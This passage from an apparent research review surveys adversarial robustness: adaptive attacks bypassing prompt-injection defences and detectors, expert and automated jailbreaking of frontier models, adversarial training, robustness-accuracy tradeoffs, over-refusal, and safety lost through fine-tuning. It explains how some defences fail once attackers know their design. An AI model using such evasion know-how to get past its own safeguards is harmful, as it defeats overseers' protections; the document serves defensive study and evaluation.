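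The defences that change the model's training did no better. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injections, let through 2% of the old attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. StruQ, another defence of this type, failed in every case tested. Circuit breakers failed against 100% of the adaptive attacks on HarmBench. This failure is the most informative because circuit breakers were meant to work regardless of the method of attack. Latent adversarial training was not among the 12 defences tested, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is less clear.

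Adaptive attacks also got past detectors, evading three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which real attackers often can't. But human participants had less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks.

The last two defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from a simple hidden task. Its designers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the new attacks always bypassed it. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for actions that the agent repeats. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew its design succeeded 95% of the time, so most of the little protection it gave depended on attackers not knowing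 how it worked.

More than 500 people took part in the human tests, and they broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, people succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%, which shows that a defence can survive a strong automated attack and still be easy for someone to break. These figures compare the combined efforts of a crowd with a single program, so a typical person may not have been better than the search.

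Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, since the tests differed. They also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. The results show that the defences didn't generalise to determined attackers, but they are weaker evidence of how much harder each defence makes an attack, which matters to a developer who only needs to deter most people.

### Larger models and more compute

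If today's models generalise badly, larger ones might do better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two families of models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the text.

Size alone didn't reliably make models more robust. For film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. For spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger models were consistently more robust only at refusing harmful requests, and those models had already received safety training.

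*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs, also finds that the benefits of size vary between types of attack. Similarly, in a comparison of commercial models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097).

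Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attacker's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. With further training it fell below 5% for models of every size, usually without losing accuracy on ordinary text.

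They then measured how far this robustness carried over:

- It held up when the same attack ran for longer, and against a different, weaker attack that also added tokens at the end.
- Training on random strings helped small models a little against the strong attack, cutting its success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less from this.
- When the attacker put the string nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving.
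- When the attacker put the string at the start, no model was reliably robust.

The last result is striking because the change is so simple. The models had learned to withstand strings at the end of a text, but even the largest, with 11.6 billion parameters, couldn't withstand them at the beginning. Larger models did generalise further, though, and Howe and colleagues suspect that even larger ones would cope with bigger departures from their training.

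Attackers and defenders can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues compared the two by working out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute increased the compute the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides keep doubling their compute. The defender did even worse against an unfamiliar type of attack.

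Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, though. If this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it, but that is a long extrapolation from small classifiers and one training method. Howe and colleagues point out that latent adversarial training finds attacks with less compute and could change the result in the defender's favour.

The two budgets also cover different things. A developer runs adversarial training once to protect the model in every conversation, whereas the attackers in this study had to search again for each example. A universal jailbreak removes that disadvantage because an attacker can find it once and reuse it.

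### How long experts need to break frontier models

Since 2024, UK AISI has recorded how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological weapons. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. Even so, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

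The improvement was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team (staff who act as attackers), one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Much of the protection evidently came from safeguards built for one subject, such as separate classifiers that detect questions about weapons, and didn't extend to others. UK AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort their developers put into defence. Models with downloadable weights remained quick to break, since anyone can cheaply remove their trained refusals.

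In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the experts needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, a better-defended subject, so the shorter time isn't evidence that progress has stopped. Hours of expert time are also a rough measure because they don't include the computation used in automated attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the team's software sent thousands of automated prompts to another AI system until its safeguards failed.

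FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested four leading models in July 2026 on weapons and hacking requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the testers combined known jailbreaking tricks in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways guided by experts. This is a good test of new combinations of known tricks. If none of the 1,000 random combinations works on a model, probably fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations do. The test can't rule out that a trick outside the collection would work.

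### Training against an AI attacker

OpenAI has since tried adversarial training on a much larger scale, training GPT-5.6 on injections from an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. An early version of GPT-Red found a new type of injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. According to The Hacker News (2026), this type of injection works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

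That shows that OpenAI can repair a known weakness. A better test of generalisation would use an attacker that played no part in the training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and has limited ability with attacks hidden in images, so a model trained only against it might be vulnerable to those attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of this sort for a model released in September. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In other tests, attackers "quite different" from the ones used in training held conversations with the model and adapted to its replies. The model did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test. OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests on its hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

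OpenAI's training against prompt injection seems to generalise, but much less than the company's own tests would suggest. On those tests, which use GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect injections fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. On 1,810 attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The difference in measures explains little of this gap. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would have fallen only about 3.5-fold.

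Even the Gray Swan figure may be too favourable, because people wrote those attacks before GPT-6 Astra came out. An attacker who studied the new model would probably do better. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that reuse old attacks, although here the defence has at least faced unfamiliar ones.

AI systems can now design strong attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A safeguard that once took an expert seven hours to break may therefore now be broken with computation alone. Evaluators will need to report how much computation an attack used as well as how many hours people spent on it, and to retest old defences whenever a stronger attacking model appears. They will probably still need people, at least until automated attackers find the kinds of weakness that the human participants found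 and the search missed.

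## What robustness costs in ordinary performance

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at its ordinary job. It made KataGo somewhat weaker at Go, and it lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unattacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network got 87.3% of unattacked pictures right, while *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.3% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The robust network therefore makes nearly three times as many mistakes on these pictures.

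Some researchers think the data make a loss like this unavoidable. Others blame current training methods.

### Data that force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training examples. Their data are like those in Tramèr and Boneh's example. Each input has one strong number, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak, noisy numbers, each with a signal of size η.

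With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, adding up the weak numbers gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong number alone is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak ones to do better. But an attacker who can change each number by 2η, here 0.06, can make the weak numbers look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

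$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof compares attacked inputs with ordinary ones. Let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong number is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong number is wrong.

1. The overall clean error rate is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.
2. Suppose the strong number is right and the attacker reverses the weak ones. The result looks just like an ordinary input with the opposite label and a wrong strong number. The classifier gives the wrong label to a share B of those inputs, and that label is the correct one for the attacked input. It is therefore right with probability B.
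3. By the same reasoning, if the strong number is wrong, the classifier is right under attack with probability A.
4. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A. Given the limit on clean error, it is highest when A = 0 and B = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier can reach 95% on both measures by using only the strong number.

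The conflict disappears if p = 1, because the strong number is then enough by itself. For photographs, the conflict therefore depends on whether they contain signals that are both accurate enough and hard to alter.

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10, their network's clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, and adversarial training with a budget of 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255 reduced it to 89.6%, 86.5% or 79.6%. On MNIST, training against small changes did not reduce clean accuracy. When they had few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but this benefit faded as they added more images.

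### Fragile features and crowded networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that real images contain many "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter and make no sense to people.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a new network only on deliberately mislabelled pictures. For example, the researchers might alter a picture of a dog slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". The new network learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly. Since the training labels look wrong to a person, the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes. If so, a robust network has to ignore information that an ordinary one can use, and we should expect it to lose some accuracy.

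Not everyone accepts this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* examines whether the fragile patterns are useful in general. If they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* points out that some attacks exploit "adversarial bugs", which are flaws in one particular network rather than patterns in the data. Fixing such a bug needn't reduce accuracy, since the network loses no useful information.

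*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests a different cause, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This works well on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many together. If 80 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, increasing each by 0.1 increases the target by 0.8.

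They tested this on small models that had to encode 100 features in 20 neurons and then recover them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. This would explain the loss of accuracy, because a network that represents fewer features has less capacity. It also suggests that larger networks should lose less accuracy, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's finding that a smooth fit requires many more parameters.

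The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker. Nobody can yet control superposition in them, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly by testing how well a second network could break down the activations of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, into separate features. The decomposition worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests they have less superposition. However, a network that had learned to ignore fragile features would also have fewer features to represent, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

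### Whether real images force the choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. They measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, defining the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels were about 54 levels apart, while the usual attacker can change each value by at most 8. In the other three datasets, the gap was also at least three times the usual limit, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

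If the classes are that far apart, a classifier that labels each picture with the nearest class is both accurate and robust, for the same reason as in Pal and colleagues' proof. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to separated classes, because the noise in their example makes the classes overlap.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a finite sample can seem well separated even when the classes overlap. In a sample of 100,000 inputs from the data of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000, noise would typically make even the closest two inputs with different labels differ by about 4 in at least one number, far more than the attacker's 0.06. These data would easily pass the test, yet no classifier for them is both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result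 doesn't guarantee perfect performance on new data.

Their evidence about training is more convincing. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of new ones. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 99.8% for the training set and 83.5% for new ones. So the network could be both accurate and robust on pictures it had seen, but had difficulty generalising to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification (2024)* also describes the problem as learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

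If poor generalisation is the cause, standard ways of improving it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

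Whatever causes the tradeoff, developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues divide a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Some inputs it gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to a border between labels that an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, penalizes each group separately:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)} \Big[\, \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, f_{\theta}(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

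The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, D measures how much an attack changes the network's output. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between "yes" and "no". An attacker who can move a point by ε can always fool a classifier that labels every point correctly. A classifier that always answers "yes" never changes its answer under attack, but it is wrong half the time. Giving robustness a small weight favours the first classifier, and giving it a large weight favours the second.

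Zhang and colleagues tried different weights on real images:

| Weight (1/λ) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, robustness caused almost no loss of clean accuracy, probably because the task is easier.

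### What extra data change

Changing the weight improves clean or robust accuracy at the expense of the other, but more training data can improve both. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lists two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and training method. Adding extra pictures to the standard training set raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%.

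This is good evidence that the proof by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy on photographs. In their example, the limit holds no matter how much data the network is trained on, so the part of the loss that extra data removes must have another cause, probably poor generalisation.

The second term in TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled pictures. Most of the leading CIFAR-10 networks now use synthetic pictures made by image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained one network entirely on synthetic pictures. It reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the best earlier network of its type.

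### The best networks so far

The table compares the leading robust networks with the best undefended ones. The last column shows how much clean accuracy robust networks lose on average, counting only those whose exact design also has a published undefended score. The undefended scores and average losses come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust networks with undefended ones because papers on robustness rarely include this comparison.

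| Data and budget | Leader, clean | Leader, robust | Best undefended, clean | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and robust training reduces ordinary performance much more there. The gap between the two clean columns overstates this reduction, since the best undefended networks often have better designs. The last column is a fairer measure, but it averages over networks from several years, including many weak ones.

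The ℓ2 and ImageNet leaders may be less robust than their scores in the table. Both use MeanSparse, which adds a component to an already robust network to damp small variations in its activations. On CIFAR-10, one MeanSparse network had a robust accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the added component cut this to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% that the network scored without the component. The same thing happened to the other two MeanSparse networks in RobustBench's ℓ∞ rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

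Combining two networks can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS blends the answers of a robust network and an accurate one. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. Compared with the leader, it is eight points higher in clean accuracy and less than one point lower in robust accuracy, though it uses extra training data.

Whether a robust network is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. Yang and colleagues note that most systems meet far more ordinary inputs than attacks, which may tempt designers to forgo robustness. RobustBench includes an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leading robust network makes fewer mistakes overall than this one if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of inputs. Compared with the best undefended network, the threshold is about 7%, assuming that network also fails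 under every attack. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally bad, and they would be lower where attackers aim for the most damaging ones.

### How far more computation can go

The leading CIFAR-10 network came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

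$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss on test pictures, a mixture of clean and attacked performance. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants, though B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but not E.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Scaling up further produced the record of 73.7%.

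The longer-term prediction is that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. This prediction extrapolates very far from one type of network and one dataset, and a better training method could change it.

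The record still stood on RobustBench in April 2026, possibly because researchers had stopped submitting rather than because progress had stalled. Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### Attacked images that also mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack was responsible for some of the remaining errors. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They showed these altered pictures to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, and judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. On 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

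If people could classify all the pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to where the formula predicts that networks will stop improving. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

Three people from one research team are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Still, Mądry and colleagues' formula assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer, and the result suggests this isn't quite true of the standard budget on such small pictures. Changes of 8 levels were sometimes enough to make a picture look like something else, even though the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are 54 levels apart. The distance between classes in a dataset is therefore a limited guide to how much a picture can change before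 people see something different. A network with perfect robust accuracy on this test would have to disagree with people about what some of the pictures show.

### Over-refusal in language models

When robustness makes a language model less useful, the usual reason is over-refusal, meaning that the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks but useless, like a classifier that always answers "yes". A low attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal.

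Measured losses in ordinary performance vary with the defence. Su and colleagues' change to safety training made a model slightly less helpful. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training usually left accuracy on ordinary text unchanged, but most of their tasks were simple classifications, which don't measure whether a chatbot has become less helpful. Separate classifiers can also block harmless requests, although Anthropic's final system rarely did.

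Some over-refusal is probably unavoidable. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in exactly the same words. A model given only the question must treat them alike, so it will either refuse the nurse or help the poisoner. Better training can't separate these cases, though information about the user might.

The proofs that robustness requires some loss of ordinary accuracy apply to data where the same input can call for different answers, or where an attacker can reverse the accurate signals. Nobody has proved that photographs have either property. The losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from present methods, and they have shrunk as researchers have added data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that further progress will require a very large amount of computation long before robust accuracy reaches the level of people.

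## Whether repairs last, and what regression testing costs

After making a network robust, developers still retrain it on new data, adapt it to new tasks and repair weaknesses that attackers find. Any of these updates can undo an earlier repair, so a defender who tries to stop a whole class of attacks one attack at a time has to keep the old repairs working while adding new ones.

### Why a repair disturbs other behaviour

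A network uses the same weights for every input, so a repair rarely affects only the input it was meant for. In the linear classifier from the worked example, training raises the score of an input a by adding a small multiple η of a to the weights. The score of any other input b then changes by

$$\eta \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Suppose the repair raises a's score by 5, and the sum for b is a fifth of the sum for a. Then b's score rises by 1. If it was −0.5 before the repair and the right answer was "no", the classifier now wrongly answers "yes". Small updates to a deep network work in much the same way, except that the sum uses the two inputs' gradients instead of the inputs themselves.

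*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that inputs close to a border between labels flip most easily. Robustness is especially easy to lose because an attack has already pushed the input towards a border, so a slight movement of the border can let the attack through.

### Negative flips

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. The equivalent for a classifier is a negative flip, an input that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. They measured both kinds of flip on m test inputs:

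$$\mathrm{NF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \;\text{and}\; \hat{y}_{\text{new}}(x_j) \neq y_j\big]$$

$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \;\text{and}\; \hat{y}_{\text{new}}(x''_j) \neq y_j\big]$$

Here $y_j$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ is the label a network gives, and **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, $x'_j$ is the attack found against the old network and $x''_j$ is the attack found against the new one. A robustness negative flip is an input on which the old network withstands attack but the new one does not.

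Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and replaced each with each of the others. Even when the new network was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the test images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the attack had failed against the old network but succeeded against the new one. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The new network withstood attacks on 7.2% of images where the old one had failed, but it failed on 6.3% where the old one had withstood them, which is more than a tenth of all the images on which the old network had been robust.

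Different research teams trained these networks separately, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing one robust network with another, which is a bigger change than repairing one. Some of the flips may also be spurious, because the formula counts a flip when the search misses a weakness in the old network but finds the same weakness in the new one.

Angioni and colleagues propose robustness-congruent adversarial training, which trains the new network further on attacked images. The training rewards correct answers and outputs close to the new network's original ones. On attacked images that the old network gets right, it also rewards matching the old network's outputs. Over the ten updates the researchers studied most closely, this cut negative flips from an average of 2.9% of images to 1.9%. Robustness negative flips fell only from 4.9% to 4.7%, a difference of fewer than four images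 out of the 2,000 tested, and became more common in three of the ten updates.

An older method copies the old network only on unattacked images. It reduced ordinary negative flips further, by 1.6 points, so a developer who tested only clean accuracy would have preferred it. But it raised robustness negative flips by 11 points, and in one update the share of images on which attacks succeeded rose from 41% to 84%.

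Angioni and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, training with a limit on flips can still find the best network that respects the limit. The proof doesn't show how good that network is.

### Repairing one network again and again

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a series of repairs in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist small ℓ2 changes, then updated it three times, as a defender might after learning of new attacks. The first new attack warps the picture slightly, the second makes bounded ℓ∞ changes, and the third alters the colours.

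The table shows accuracy under the warping attack after each update, and final accuracy when the attacker may use whichever of the four attacks works best.

| Attacks used in each update | After the warping update | After the ℓ∞ update | After the colour update | Final, best of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Newest only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
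| One known attack per batch | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongest known attack on each picture | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

When each update used only the newest attack, two further updates almost completely erased the repair for warped pictures. The network's accuracy on them fell to 3.9%, close to the 2.1% it got before training on any.

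The penalty in the table discourages large changes in the network's output scores under any attack. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference in average loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the scores, apart from a sampling error. A network whose scores barely change under either attack should do about equally well against both. The penalty helped, but it couldn't replace continued training on old attacks. The penalized network classified 48.2% of warped images correctly before it had trained on any, but when each update used only the newest attack, its accuracy on them ended at 25.8%.

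Training on old attacks takes more computation as the list grows if each update uses the strongest known attack on each picture. Such updates took 4.0 hours with two known attacks, 5.6 with three and 8.5 with four. Updates that used one known attack per batch took about 2.3 hours regardless of the number of attacks. With the penalty, the initial training and three updates took 27 hours in total. Training a new network on the strongest of the four attacks took 61 hours and made it only 2.5 points more robust. On two other image datasets, training a new network gave better results than updating the existing one.

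### Safety lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, can make it less robust. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a leading model on ordinary, harmless instructions made it comply with more harmful requests. According to *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for repairing such losses, other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open models.

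*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes fine-tuning several chat models on 5,000 real messages between customers and a booking service. The average share of harmful requests that the models clearly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was greatest when the messages contained personal information.

In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), one harmless fine-tune raised the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Random changes of the same size to the weights had no detectable effect, so disturbing the weights doesn't seem to be enough to cause the increase. Another fine-tune made the model better at summarizing news but still raised the rate by 4.5 points, which a developer who checked only the summaries would have missed.

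Safety training may be easy to undo because it is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that this training works mainly through the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights. If so, fine-tuning a model to begin every answer helpfully could remove the refusal that would otherwise come first.

It is hard to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe, as *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* concludes from 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found lower safety scores in two sizes of the Qwen3 model after medical fine-tuning, with the smaller falling from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall effect of medical fine-tuning; some models became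 safer and others less safe. The effect can also depend on language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compliance with harmful prompts rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language, so a test in English alone could miss the problem.

Separate models that guard a chatbot or agent have the same weakness if developers fine-tune them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce a guard model's refusals to zero. Their remedy brought one guard, Granite Guardian, back to 75% refusals. A separate guard therefore still needs to be retested after fine-tuning.

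Some of the reported losses may be measurement error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can depend on the choice of test and automated judge, and that judges are unreliable when fine-tuning has made a model incoherent. A fall from 42.6% to single digits is probably too big to be measurement error, but a difference of a few points on one test is weak evidence of a real change.

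Repairs can also cause regressions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a finding that safety fine-tuning made models better at resisting jailbreaks but less robust on classification tasks. Its own experiments test the security of code written by successive models. For three developers, comparing only the oldest and newest models would have shown steady improvement and missed a setback in between.

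Even so, newer models are often more robust. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that success rates generally fell with each model generation. Those methods are fixed, though, and developers may have trained newer models to resist them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which included attacks that adapt to the model's replies, found that the newest of three models was the least robust.

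### The cost of testing every update

The obvious precaution is to store every successful attack and rerun them all after each repair. If each repair adds one attack, 1,000 repairs require 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000 runs. That is practical for most networks, but 10 times as many repairs would require about 100 times as many runs.

Chatbots need more runs because they usually choose their words partly at random. Majumdar and Chavan point out that seeing an attack fail in one retest is therefore not enough. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester has to see it fail about 300 times in a row. With 300 runs per case, the 500,000 runs become 150 million.

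Rerunning stored cases has a more basic limitation. It shows whether an old attack still fails, but a slightly different attack might now succeed. Measuring robustness negative flips therefore takes a fresh search against the new network. With 10,000 inputs, 10 random starting points for each and 100 steps from each start, the search needs

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 = 10 \text{ million}$$

gradient evaluations after every update. Measuring clean accuracy on the same inputs takes 10,000 runs, and each is cheaper because it doesn't involve a gradient. Over 1,000 updates, the attack searches add up to 10 billion gradient evaluations.

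Researchers often run smaller tests. Angioni and colleagues used 2,000 images and 50 steps, and Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks in many of their comparisons to save time. Shorter searches are more likely to miss a regression. Searches over text can take even longer. One standard method makes 256,000 queries to find a single string, so testing 1,000 harmful requests would take 256 million queries per update.

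Developers also have to recompute certificates after changing a network's weights, because a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. With randomized smoothing and 100,000 noisy copies of each input, recertifying 10,000 inputs takes a billion runs of the network. With Lipschitz networks, once a developer has checked the Lipschitz constants of the new layers, testing certified robustness takes little more computation than testing accuracy.

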